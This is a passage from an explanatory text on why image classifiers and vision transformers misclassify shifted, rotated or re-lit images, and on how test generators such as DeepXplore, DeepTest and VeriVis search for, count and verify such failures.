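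Some shifts preserve equivariance. After one halving, moving the image by an even number of pixels still moves the activation map exactly. Zhang measured this inside a network with five halvings and found that the required step doubled with each one, reaching 32 pixels after the last. For InceptionResNetV2, a larger network, Azulay and Weiss put the step at 60 pixels in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is exact.

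The LeNet described earlier halves its maps only twice, so they shift exactly when the image moves by a multiple of 4 pixels. But it does not add up the values in each map at the end. Its layer of 500 units has a separate weight for each position in each map, so even a perfectly shifted map gives those units different sums. The design therefore does not guarantee the same prediction for a digit 4 in the corner as for one in the middle.

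Two experiments by Azulay and Weiss support the explanation. First, they trained simple classifiers on the activations at different depths of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time when the classifier used early layers, and more often when it used deeper ones. They also trained a network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly shift-invariant and about 80% accurate, similar to a version with subsampling. Such a network would be hard to use on large photographs because it would need so much computation.

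A remedy that needs less computation is to blur before subsampling. In Zhang's example, this changes the two results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ but have the same total. On ImageNet, the share of images to which ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave the same label at two different positions rose by only 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur.

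Azulay and Weiss show why blurring does not fully remove the effect of a shift. If a row of zeros containing a single 1 is blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and only every second value is kept, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the position of the 1. Both rows add up to 8, so a sum over positions would be the same for either. But if the next unit passes on only values above 5, it passes on nothing from the first row and the 6 from the second. Whether this happens depends on the weights and constants the network has learned.

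In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) let the activations determine which set of positions the network keeps, instead of always keeping the even ones. A rule such as "keep the set with the larger total" would select 1, 1, 1, 1 in Zhang's example both before and after the shift. They report 100% consistency under shifts without a loss of accuracy. This works for shifts by whole pixels, but content in a real photograph can also move by half a pixel.

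### Vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it as convolutional networks do. A typical one cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It then adds a second list of numbers to each token to encode the patch's position. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on how well the tokens match.

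*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) shows that this design has the same weakness. Cutting an image into patches is mathematically a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. When the image shifts sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so the tokens' values change, not just their order. The position codes, standard attention and the activation functions also break equivariance.

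Michaeli and Soudry built a version that avoids or reduces each of these problems and trained it on ImageNet. They compared it with XCiT, a transformer that also contains some convolutional layers. A random whole-pixel shift changed the small XCiT model's prediction for 8.6% of images and the redesigned model's for only 0.5%. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.0% and 81.8%. However, training the redesigned model took 487 hours instead of 69, mainly because the extra filtering runs slowly on current graphics processors.

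In these tests, pixels shifted off one side of the image reappeared on the other. Michaeli and Soudry also tried more realistic shifts. When the window moved by whole pixels, a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models compared, but it did better than three models with more convolution-like designs when the shift was a fraction of a pixel. Neither architecture is therefore more stable under every type of shift.

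Training on very large image collections reduces the problem but does not remove it. Shifman and Weiss tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with realistic one-pixel shifts. The label changed in 2.4% of cases for DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and in 5.5% for ResNet-50. DINOv2's internal description of the image was much less stable than its label. For about 38% of the photographs, at least one of the allowed one-pixel shifts changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class DINOv2 placed closest to the photograph.

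### Rotation, shear and scale inside the network

Convolution has no built-in way to handle rotation or scale, because each filter has a fixed orientation and size. A 3 by 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right responds to brightness that increases from left to right. If the tester rotates the image by an angle q, the filter's response to a smooth increase in brightness is proportional to cos q. The response drops by less than 2% at 10 degrees and by 13% at 30 degrees, and it falls to zero at 90 degrees. Another filter may respond to the new direction instead, but the next layer weights that filter differently.

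Later layers combine parts in fixed arrangements, such as a horizontal bar above a slanted stroke for a 7. Rotation turns the parts and moves them relative to each other. A horizontal shear tilts the slanted stroke but leaves the bar horizontal, so unlike rotation, it changes the angle between them.

Scaling changes the width of strokes and the distances between parts. A 5 by 5 filter in LeNet can cover a stroke 3 pixels wide and the background on both sides. If the digit doubles in size, the stroke becomes 6 pixels wide and the filter fits inside it, where every pixel has the same value. A scale factor above 1.4 can also push parts of an MNIST digit outside the frame.

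Small rotations and scalings are less of a problem in principle. Over a small patch, a slight rotation looks almost like a translation. Azulay and Weiss prove that a sum over an activation map stays the same when each detected part only translates, even if the parts move by different amounts, as long as the map has no variation too fast for its sampling to capture. Ordinary networks often fail that condition, so even tiny changes of scale can matter. Azulay and Weiss found that enlarging a 100-pixel picture by one pixel, which moves its edges by only half a pixel, could change the predicted label.

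A network can be built to handle rotation, for example by including several rotated copies of each filter. Zhang lists designs for rotation, reflection and scaling, but standard classifiers do not use them and have to learn from examples what a tilted 7 looks like.

### Brightness inside the network

A brightness change does not move anything, so its effect is easier to follow. On the seed image, a unit in the first layer computes z = Σwᵢpᵢ + c, where wᵢ are its weights and c is its constant. After the change p′ = a·p + b, and without clipping, it computes

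z′ = a·Σwᵢpᵢ + b·Σwᵢ + c

If the weights add up to zero, as in the filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1, the shift b has no effect. Otherwise, b changes the sum z by the same amount at every position. Suppose the weights add up to 0.5 and the network takes pixel values from 0 to 1. A shift of 30 is then 30/255, or about 0.118, and raises z by 0.059. With ReLU, any unit whose sum was between −0.059 and 0 now has a positive output, which can happen across the whole background.

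The gain has a milder effect. In a network with only weights, ReLU and pooling, and no added constants, a positive gain a would multiply every activation by a, including the ten raw output values, so the label would stay the same. Real networks have constants, so this holds only approximately.

The input normalisation that many networks use often does not correct a change in brightness. It usually subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation that the developer computed once from the training set, so an image that is 30 levels too bright stays too bright. If the standard deviation is 60, every input is 0.5 too high. Batch normalisation, a common step between layers, normally uses stored averages after training, so it does not adjust to a single bright image either. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each image would cancel any positive gain and any shift, except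 where pixels had clipped.

Transformers use layer normalisation, which does compute its statistics from the current image. For value j of token i, the formula is

X̂ᵢⱼ = (Xᵢⱼ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the values in that token, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding the same amount to all the values in a token has no effect. But a brighter image adds a different amount to each value, depending on the weights that turn patches into tokens. Take a token with the values 1, 2, 3. If the brightness change adds 1, 0, −1, the token becomes 2, 2, 2, and normalisation turns it into three zeros. So layer normalisation removes only part of the shift.

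### What the formulas predict

These mechanisms should produce different patterns of failure. Under translation, the score should jump up and down as the object moves, rather than fall steadily with distance, until part of the object leaves the frame. This is because only some shifts match the network's subsampling steps. Azulay and Weiss plotted scores for objects moving across an image and found such jagged curves.

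Small rotations should have little effect because the filter responses fall slowly at small angles, but the effect should grow with the angle as the outer parts of the object keep moving. It should also depend on the object's shape, since rotation changes a 7 much more than a round 0. Shear should affect tall objects most because it moves each point in proportion to its height above or below the centre. Enlargement should do much more harm once the object no longer fits in the frame, and shrinking should do much more once the object's strokes become thinner than a pixel.

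A moderate brightness change should matter less than a large one that clips, because clipping removes the differences between pixels that edge filters depend on. Complementing an image loses no information, but it reverses the sign of every difference. A filter whose sum was 300 at an edge now gives −300, which ReLU replaces with zero, and filters of the opposite sign give positive outputs instead. A network trained only on dark ink should therefore do badly on complemented digits, even though a person can read them easily.

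A tester cannot work out from the formulas alone at which angle a network will misclassify a particular 7. The label changes when another class's raw value overtakes the highest one, and both the initial gap between them and how fast it shrinks depend on the learned weights and the seed image. A network can also be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 15 and right again at 20, so a tester who tries only 10 and 20 will miss the error.

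## Experiments that sample or search for failing transformations

Testers cannot tell from the formulas where a network will fail, so they transform many images, run the network on them and collect the ones it gets wrong. Researchers call a program that does this automatically a test input generator. These programs differ in how they choose parameter values and in what they compare the network's output with, but most follow the same steps.

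### The common recipe

1. Collect seed images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Choose the transformations and a parameter range for each, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.
3. Pick parameter values within those ranges and transform each seed.
4. Run the network on each transformed image and compare its answer with the seed's label.
5. Save every image for which the two differ, along with its seed and parameter values.
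6. Divide the number of failures by the number of images tested to get the failure rate.

Nobody has to label the transformed images, because step 4 reuses the seed's label. This relies on a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how a program's outputs should relate when its input changes. For a classifier, the rule is

f(T(x, θ)) = f(x) for every θ in the parameter range

Software testers have used such rules since at least 1998. Tian and colleagues give the example of a program p that adds two numbers. For any a and b, p(a, b) should equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), so a tester can catch a mistake without knowing the correct sum. But a program that always returns 0 also satisfies this rule, just as a classifier that labels every image a 7 satisfies the rule for images. The recipe therefore starts with seeds that the network classifies correctly.

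An image saved in step 5 meets the first two conditions of the working definition. It is only a candidate corner case, because the recipe does not check whether people recognise the object or whether the training data contained similar images.

For some classifiers, no transformation changes an image's correct label. BIAS-ID (2026) studies detectors of AI-generated images, which classify pictures by origin rather than content. A generated portrait is still generated after a tester rotates it by 90 degrees or darkens it until the face is unrecognisable. The metamorphic relation therefore holds over a much wider range of transformations than it does for digits, although a person can no longer confirm the label by looking.

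### What a failure rate measures

The failure rate depends on whether the tester counts images or seeds. Suppose a tester rotates 100 seeds to ten angles each, and 50 of the 1,000 images fail. The failure rate per image is 5%. The share of seeds that fail at one or more angles is 10% if ten seeds fail at five angles each, and 50% if 50 seeds fail at one angle each.

Images made from the same seed are also not independent tests. With 1,000 unrelated images, the sampling error on a 5% failure rate would be about 0.7 percentage points. If all the failures come from ten seeds, the error is about 1.5 points, because the result depends heavily on how many such seeds the tester picked. Adding more seeds would then reduce the error much more than adding more angles.

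A tester who picks parameter values at random can miss failures. If a digit fails over 1% of the allowed range, 100 random values miss the failing part 37% of the time, and 300 values miss it 5% of the time. Evenly spaced values can also skip a narrow failing interval, and repeating the experiment with the same values will not find it.

The number of tests also grows quickly. Tian and colleagues applied seven transformations at ten strengths each to 1,000 road images, which produced 70,000 images without combining any transformations. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* lists the size of the input space among the main difficulties in finding corner cases. Many programs therefore search, using the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next. A search usually finds more failures for the same effort, but the share of its images that fail no longer estimates how often a randomly chosen transformation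 would cause a failure.

### Networks that check one another

Pei and colleagues designed DeepXplore to work without any labels. It runs several networks that do the same job and looks for images on which they disagree. It starts with a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image so as to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x)

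where the sum runs over all the networks except j. Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's score for class c, so the first term keeps the other networks on their original answer and the second moves network j away from it. The last term, fₙ(x), is the activation of a unit that no earlier test image has activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three aims.

The program computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels, as an adversarial attack does, but then restricts how the pixels may change. Under the lighting constraint, it shifts every pixel by the same amount and uses the gradient, averaged over the whole image, only to choose whether to brighten or darken it. Whole-number pixel values allow only 510 possible shifts, so a tester could try them all.

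DeepXplore can also cover part of an image, either with a single rectangle placed anywhere in the picture or with many tiny dark patches that imitate dirt on a lens. With the rectangle, it changes only the pixels inside, each according to its own gradient. This makes the result closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a transformation with a few parameters, except that people can see it.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, nine of which took images as input. For their main counts, they allowed only lighting changes and drew 2,000 seeds from the test set for each run. On MNIST, the program found 1,073 disagreements for LeNet-1, 1,968 for LeNet-4 and 827 for LeNet-5. On ImageNet, it found between 1,969 and 1,996 for each of three networks. Finding a disagreement took about a second on average on a laptop.

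The program keeps changing an image until the networks disagree, and the lighting constraint limits the change only to the range of valid pixel values, so these counts do not mean that nearly every change in lighting makes an ImageNet classifier fail. Another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how large the changes can be. The absolute changes to a digit's 784 pixels added up to between 171 and 283 on average. The pixel values presumably ran from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 these totals would mean a change of less than half a level per pixel. If so, the average change per pixel was 22% to 36% of the full range, or 56 to 92 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, which is easy to see.

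A disagreement also does not show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues suggest a majority vote, but if two of three networks make the same mistake, the vote marks the correct one as wrong. If all three make it, the program finds nothing. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely because developers build and train most networks independently. But the three networks in each of their image experiments shared a training set, so any lighting missing from that set was new to all three. Such networks are most likely to share errors caused by gaps in the training data.

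The method works less well on networks that are very similar. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with altered versions of itself. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the program needed 257 steps on average to find the first disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616, and when they differed by one, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the networks differed instead by one filter per layer, it needed only 70 steps.

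### Neuron coverage as a guide

The last term in DeepXplore's expression raises neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because almost any image runs all the code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random test inputs ran 100% of the code but activated at most 34% of the units in any network.

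DeepXplore argues that higher coverage makes the failures more varied. To test this, the paper compared runs on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points but raised the paper's measure of diversity by 7% to 30%. The number of disagreements fell each time, for example from 871 to 776.

The diversity measure is the average total pixel difference between the generated images and their seed. If the program can only brighten or darken the whole image, a larger difference means only a larger brightness change. Two images that are both much too bright count as more diverse than one slightly bright and one slightly dark image. The experiment therefore shows that the coverage term leads to stronger changes, but not that it finds more kinds of error.

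Tian and colleagues' DeepTest uses coverage to guide its search over transformations, first retrying those that have already activated new units. Starting from 100 road images, the search raised one network's coverage from 46% to 88% with 254 new images. Applying every transformation separately at ten strengths produced 7,000 images but reached only 75% coverage.

The search clearly raises coverage efficiently, but it is less clear whether coverage reflects what a driving network does. Tian and colleagues measured the correlation between an image's coverage and the steering angle and found 0.78 for one network but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. All three correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very weak correlation would be. A correlation of −0.1 means the ranking by coverage explains about 1% of the variation in the ranking by steering angle.

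### Steering angles instead of labels

The three networks in the DeepTest study had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. They take pictures from a car's camera and output a steering angle, not a class label, so the study contains no misclassifications. It is only indirect evidence of how the same transformations affect image classifiers.

A steering angle can be slightly off without being dangerous, so requiring exactly the same output for the seed and the transformed image would flag harmless differences. Tian and colleagues relaxed the metamorphic relation to

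(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the angle the human driver chose for the seed, θₜ is the network's angle for the transformed image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on untransformed images. The program reports an error when the left side is larger.

The main results use λ = 5. The networks' mean squared errors were between 0.05 and 0.10, and outputs from −1 to 1 represent steering angles up to 25 degrees either way. If the errors refer to that scale, a network could be off by 12.5 to 17.7 degrees before the program reported it. Each network's limit depends on its own error on ordinary images, so the least accurate network was allowed the largest deviation.

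Even the relaxed relation is wrong for some transformations. For example, rotating a road scene by 30 degrees may make the seed's steering angle incorrect. Tian and colleagues therefore added a filter that keeps a transformation at a given strength only if the network's mean squared error on the transformed images is within ε of its error on the originals, with ε set to 0.03.

The filter removes unfair tests, but it can also remove tests that reveal real weaknesses. Suppose a network steers badly on nearly every image that is 100 levels too bright. Its average error at that setting rises sharply, so the filter discards the setting and all its failures. The filter keeps only settings at which the network does well on average and fails on a few images. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to rain, fog or the images from their guided search.

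DeepTest reported 6,339 errors at these settings.

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Scaling | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
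| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Fog on the Rambo network accounts for 65% of the total. The three networks also have different weaknesses. Rain mainly affects Chauffeur, and only Rambo has errors under shear.

Rotation, shear and scaling are the transformations most likely to raise the average error, so the filter probably removed many of their stronger settings. Their low numbers therefore do not show that these changes are harmless. The parameter ranges also limited what the tests could find. Tian and colleagues rotated images in only one direction, enlarged but never shrank them, and brightened but never darkened them. These ranges exclude the slightly darker road scene on which Pei and colleagues' driving network failed.

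Tian and colleagues inspected the reported errors and judged 130 of them (2%) to be false alarms, in which the steering was safe. The share was higher for the seven simple transformations, at 27 of 330 errors (8%). The researchers all agreed on these judgements, but they describe the inspection as subjective and approximate.

### Why counting failures can mislead

The number of errors found in the DeepTest study depends heavily on its two thresholds, λ and ε. With the same networks and images, the simple transformations produce 29,649 errors at λ = 1 and ε = 0.05 but none at λ = 10 and ε = 0.01. An error count therefore means little without its thresholds, and testers cannot compare networks using counts from studies with different thresholds.

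Failure counts can also include many repeats of the same weakness. If a 7 fails at every angle from 25 to 30 degrees, a tester who moves in steps of one degree finds six failures, and a tester who moves in steps of a hundredth of a degree finds 501, but both have found the same weakness in one seed. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can produce many failing images with the same cause by making tiny changes to one of them, so they do not consider the number of failures a good measure of test quality for images.

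Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) found in *See the Forest, not Trees* that a search that only tries to collect more failures gets stuck producing similar images with a few fixed transformations. This is to be expected when every failure counts equally. Once the search has found that fog reliably makes a network misclassify images, adding slightly different fog is the easiest way to raise the count, and a failure caused by shear would add no more to it.

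DeepXplore's results show that such counts can be a poor guide to accuracy. LeNet-4 had nearly twice as many disagreements as LeNet-1, although it was slightly more accurate on the MNIST test set. ResNet50 was the most accurate of the three ImageNet networks and had the most disagreements. The differences on ImageNet are tiny, though, because the search succeeded for almost every seed, which put all three counts near the maximum.

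One remedy is to reward variety during the search. *DeepHunter* (2019) presents a fuzz tester, a program that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the promising ones as new starting points. In its experiments, choosing varied starting points mattered more for finding defects than choosing recent ones. The tester also found more defects than DeepTest and a wider variety of them, though this comparison depends on how the researchers decide that two defects are different.

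Testers can also avoid counting near-identical failures repeatedly. They can treat neighbouring angles at which the same seed fails as one failing interval, then report the share of seeds with at least one such interval for each transformation. A thousand failing versions of the same foggy scene then count as one failure. Testers should also list the transformations that produced no failures and how many images they tried for each, since finding no failures in ten attempts is much weaker evidence than finding none in ten thousand.

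### Why some seeds fail sooner than others

An average over many seeds can hide large differences between them. The per-point robustness of a seed x is the share of its allowed transformed versions that the network still classifies correctly:

r(x) = share of θ in the parameter range for which f(T(x, θ)) = y

The failure rate is 1 minus the average of r(x) over all seeds, if the tester samples each seed's range in the same way.

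Suppose a network's raw value for class 7 leads the next class by 6 on one seed and by 1 on another, and each degree of rotation in either direction reduces the lead by 0.2. The first seed keeps its label up to 30 degrees and the second only up to 5. If the tester allows rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, per-point robustness is 100% for the first seed and 25% for the second, so the average of 62.5% is far from both.

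In real networks the lead shrinks less evenly. A 7 that already leans to the right may be misclassified at only one end of the range. Pixel values in a photograph with a bright sky clip at a smaller brightness shift than those in a dark photograph.

To find failures quickly, a tester should start with seeds that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin. To estimate a failure rate, the tester should draw seeds at random, because a set of fragile seeds would make the estimate too high. The recipe makes the estimate slightly too low, since it excludes images that the network already gets wrong.

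Measuring per-point robustness takes many transformed versions of each seed. If the true value is 50%, an estimate from ten random angles has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and one from 100 angles has a standard error of 5 points. With a fixed number of tests, the tester has to choose between measuring the robustness of a few seeds precisely and estimating the average over many seeds.

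### Combinations of transformations

In practice, changes to an image often occur together, as when a camera is tilted and the light is poor. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Three transformations at six levels each give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations for every seed image, and a fourth raises this to 1,296.

A shortcut for estimating accuracy under combined transformations is to test each one separately and multiply the accuracies. If a network is right on 90% of rotated images, 80% of brightened ones and 70% of blurred ones, the estimate for all three changes together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. This assumes that the failures are independent, so a seed that fails when rotated is no more or less likely than other seeds to fail when blurred.

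This assumption is doubtful because seeds differ in robustness, and a seed on which the network has only a small lead is likely to fail under several transformations. Suppose a seed fails under the combination exactly when it fails under at least one of the three changes. Accuracy under the combination is then 70% if the same fragile seeds account for all the failures, and 40% if no seed fails under more than one change. Accuracy can fall even lower if the changes reinforce each other, so that seeds that pass every separate test fail when the tester applies all three changes together.

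Testing pairs of transformations helps to tell these cases apart. In the example, independence predicts 72% for rotation with brightness, 63% for rotation with blur and 56% for brightness with blur. If the tester measures 74%, 65% and 59% instead, the failures overlap more than independence would allow. A simple correction multiplies the first estimate by the ratio of measured to predicted accuracy for each pair:

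0.504 × (0.74 / 0.72) × (0.65 / 0.63) × (0.59 / 0.56) ≈ 0.563

TestifAI, a tool presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2026, also uses tests of single transformations and pairs of transformations to predict the results for larger combinations. Its reported prediction error is under 7%, and it needs 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network than full testing.

The tester can skip a larger share of the tests as the number of transformations grows. If one of the six levels means "no change", 91 of the 216 combinations of three transformations involve at most two real changes, so the tester can skip the other 58%. With four transformations, 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve at most two real changes, so the tester can skip the other 87%.

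A prediction of this kind estimates accuracy over a set of images but does not produce a failing image. A developer can learn from it that tilted, dim and blurred signs are a likely problem, but still has to generate such images to find out which ones fail. The prediction can also miss a failure that appears only when three changes coincide, because tests of pairs do not reveal it. Such failures are the closest counterpart to corner cases in the engineering sense.

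### Using failing images to test a detector

Testers can also use failing images to check whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. In *Deep Validation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a detector that checks each input while a classifier is in use, and evaluated it on several kinds of corner case across three datasets. The idea of checking inputs comes from ordinary software, where a program can reject a negative age or a date in the thirteenth month before using it.

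A neural network has no such list of permitted inputs. As the security research blog AISecPaperShare explains in its summary of the method, each layer learns its own function from the training data, and the rules are spread over millions of weights that nobody can translate into a specification. The detector instead relies on the observation that images of different classes produce different activation patterns as they pass through the layers.

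Pei and colleagues' experiments support this observation. They ran LeNet-5 on 100 pairs of digits from the same class and 100 pairs from different classes. Each digit activated about 84 of the network's 268 units. Pairs from the same class shared 74 active units on average, compared with 46 for pairs from different classes.

To describe the normal patterns, the detector fits a one-class support vector machine for every class at every layer. This is a method that learns from examples of only one kind and draws a boundary around most of them. For a new example it gives a signed distance, which is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. The detector adds up the discrepancies over all the layers, which one can write as

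D(x) = −Σ g(l, c, hₗ(x))

Here hₗ(x) is the set of activations in layer l, and g is the signed distance from the boundary for class c in that layer. The detector reports a corner case if D(x) is above a threshold. No correct label is available at this point, so c must be the class the network predicted.

Suppose a network classifies a tilted 7 as a 2. The detector compares the tilted 7's activations with those of the 2s in the training set. If the signed distances in three layers are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.9, the total discrepancy is the negative of their sum, 1.2. An ordinary 2 with distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 has a discrepancy of −1.2, so a threshold of 0 separates the two. The tilted 7 looks normal in the first layer, which responds mainly to short edges, so a detector that checked only that layer would miss it.

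The number of boundaries is the number of classes times the number of layers. A classifier with ten digit classes and four layers needs 40, but one with a thousand ImageNet classes and 50 layers would need 50,000. A developer could reduce this number by checking only some of the layers.

The choice of test images strongly affects how good such a detector appears. The detector measures how unusual the activations are, not whether the answer is wrong, so it may also flag a tilted 4 that the network reads correctly. If a tester compares only failing rotated digits with untouched ones, a detector that merely recognises rotation gets a perfect score. Including correctly classified rotated digits would expose this. Steps 4 and 5 of the recipe already identify these digits, but most generators discard them.

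## Checking every transformation in a range

A test input generator may find no failing image even when one exists. It tries only some rotation angles, and the classifier may fail in a narrow interval between two of them, however closely they are spaced.

The gaps matter partly because failures don't always begin at one threshold and continue from there. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, tested this on MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier. Blurring a photograph almost always changed its label once the blur was wide enough. But when they tried every brightness shift from −100 to 100 on another photograph, they saw no obvious pattern in which shifts changed the label. Their tool, VeriVis, could try every shift because digital images change in steps.

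### Why the number of images is finite

An angle can take any value, but pixel positions and pixel values are whole numbers. Two angles that are close enough together therefore produce exactly the same image, and one run of the network covers both. Pei and colleagues list "critical parameter values" c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ, chosen so that for any c between two neighbours cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁,

T(I, c) = T(I, cᵢ) or T(I, c) = T(I, cᵢ₊₁)

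where I is the image. No value between two neighbours on the list gives a new image.

Suppose a program rotates a 3 by 3 pixel image anticlockwise about its centre and fills each new pixel with the value of the nearest source pixel. If the centre is at (0, 0), the pixel to its right is at (1, 0). After a rotation by q, that pixel corresponds to the point (cos q, −sin q) in the source image. At 20 degrees this point is (0.94, −0.34), which rounds to (1, 0), so the pixel keeps its value. Past 30 degrees, the second coordinate drops below −0.5 and the nearest source pixel becomes (1, −1). Past 60 degrees, the first coordinate drops below 0.5 and the nearest source pixel becomes (0, −1).

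The other three edge pixels change at the same angles. The corner pixels are farther from the centre and change at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees, while the centre pixel never changes. With the pixels lettered a to i from the top left, the rotation produces these images:

| Angle | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | a b c | d e f | g h i |
| 24.3° to 30° | b b f | d e f | d h h |
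| 30° to 60° | b c f | a e i | d g h |
| 60° to 65.7° | b f f | b e h | d d h |
| 65.7° to 90° | c f i | b e h | a d g |

Five runs cover every angle from 0 to 90 degrees except the four boundary angles. Several pixels tie at the boundaries, and the rounding rule may produce an extra image, so a careful tester tests those angles too. If the network classifies every image correctly, no angle in the range can make it fail. The tester needs only the network's answers, not its weights, so they can check a commercial service the same way.

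### How long the lists are

For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, VeriVis has to check at most 95,496 angles for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. A tester who tried every tenth of a degree would check 41 angles. The number of angles VeriVis checks grows roughly with the cube of the image's side length, because a larger image has more pixels and its outer pixels move farther.

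Brightness is much easier to check because shifts from −100 to 100 give only 200 changed images, whatever the image size. Contrast takes longer because different pixel values round up or down at different gains, which gives 32,512 values to check for gains between 0.5 and 2.

Checking one photograph on VGG-19, a large classifier of the time, took 5 seconds for brightness and about 12 minutes for rotation on a laptop with a graphics processor. At that speed, checking rotation for 10,000 photographs would take 83 days. Widening the range to 30 degrees either way would make the list about 15 times as long, and each photograph would take roughly three hours. This explains why Pei and colleagues used such narrow ranges, changing the scale by at most 1% and shearing images by at most 0.01.

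The rotation list is this short only if the program copies the nearest pixel. With bilinear interpolation, a pixel that moves from a black neighbour to a white one can pass through 254 shades of grey, and each shade makes a new image. If the program rounds to whole numbers, the list is still finite, but it depends on the photograph and can be hundreds of times longer. If it passes unrounded values to the network, listing the images is no longer practical.

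### VeriVis's results in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen vision systems: six ImageNet classifiers, four driving networks and five commercial services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They checked twelve properties, each requiring the output to stay the same under one kind of change, or nearly the same for steering angles. The changes were two types of blur, two filters that thin or thicken bright areas, contrast, brightness, a covering patch, rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection. All fifteen systems violated at least one property. On average, 5% of the listed rotation angles changed Xception's label and 27% changed VGG-19's. Each average covers only ten photographs, so a few that are especially sensitive to rotation could account for most of it.

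In this study, a violation is any change from the network's first answer, whether or not that answer was right. This matters especially for the commercial services, which return overlapping tags. Google's service labelled one picture "spider" and "arachnid", in that order, and swapping the two would count as a violation. Each query cost a tenth of a cent, so checking the rotation list for a single photograph would have cost about 95 dollars. Pei and colleagues therefore checked the services only on properties with shorter lists.

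The paper reports that VeriVis verified 31.7% of test images on average. This average covers only MobileNet and four properties, each of which produces just three or four images per photograph. It excludes rotation and brightness. Of 100,000 photographs, 28.5% passed for one type of blur, 34.6% and 31.0% for the two filters, and 32.8% for reflection. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%, so many photographs that it normally classified correctly must have failed at least one of these small sets of changes.

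VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as earlier methods. This comparison covered only brightness, and the baseline was the gradient search from DeepXplore. Since there were only 200 brightness shifts to try, a ratio of 64.8 means the gradient search found at most about three violations per image. A large ratio is unsurprising, because the gradient search looks for a failing image, while VeriVis counts every failing shift.

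Combining transformations multiplies the number of cases to check. Two degrees of rotation combined with 200 brightness shifts gives 19 million images for a single photograph. Pei and colleagues tried smaller combinations on MobileNet and found more violations than the product of the separate counts. This doesn't show that transformations cause new failures together, as they inferred, because the count can exceed the product without any interaction. On average, about 4 of 9 blur sizes and 23 of 200 brightness shifts failed separately, and the product of these counts is 92. If a combination fails whenever either part fails alone, 915 of the 1,800 combinations fail.

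### Proofs over a continuous range

A verifier can calculate limits on the network's outputs across a range of transformations without listing the images. It first finds the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then calculates the resulting limits layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change within the range.

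The calculated limits can be much too wide. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tester allows brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1. Each pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a unit subtracts one from the other, its calculated limits are −0.2 and 0.2, although the true difference is always 0 because both pixels shift together. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the limits are useless.

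Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, dealt with this by cutting the range into pieces and checking each one separately. With ten pieces, the limits in the example shrink to −0.02 and 0.02. They also trained networks to be easy to verify, using the loss

κ · ℓ(f(P(x, θ)), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(P(x, θ̃)), y)

Here P transforms the image x by a random amount θ, and ℓ is the ordinary loss. The second term uses the worst scores f̂ that the limits allow over a small interval θ̃ around θ, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, a network trained this way provably labels 94.2% of the 10,000 test images correctly under every rotation up to 30 degrees either way.

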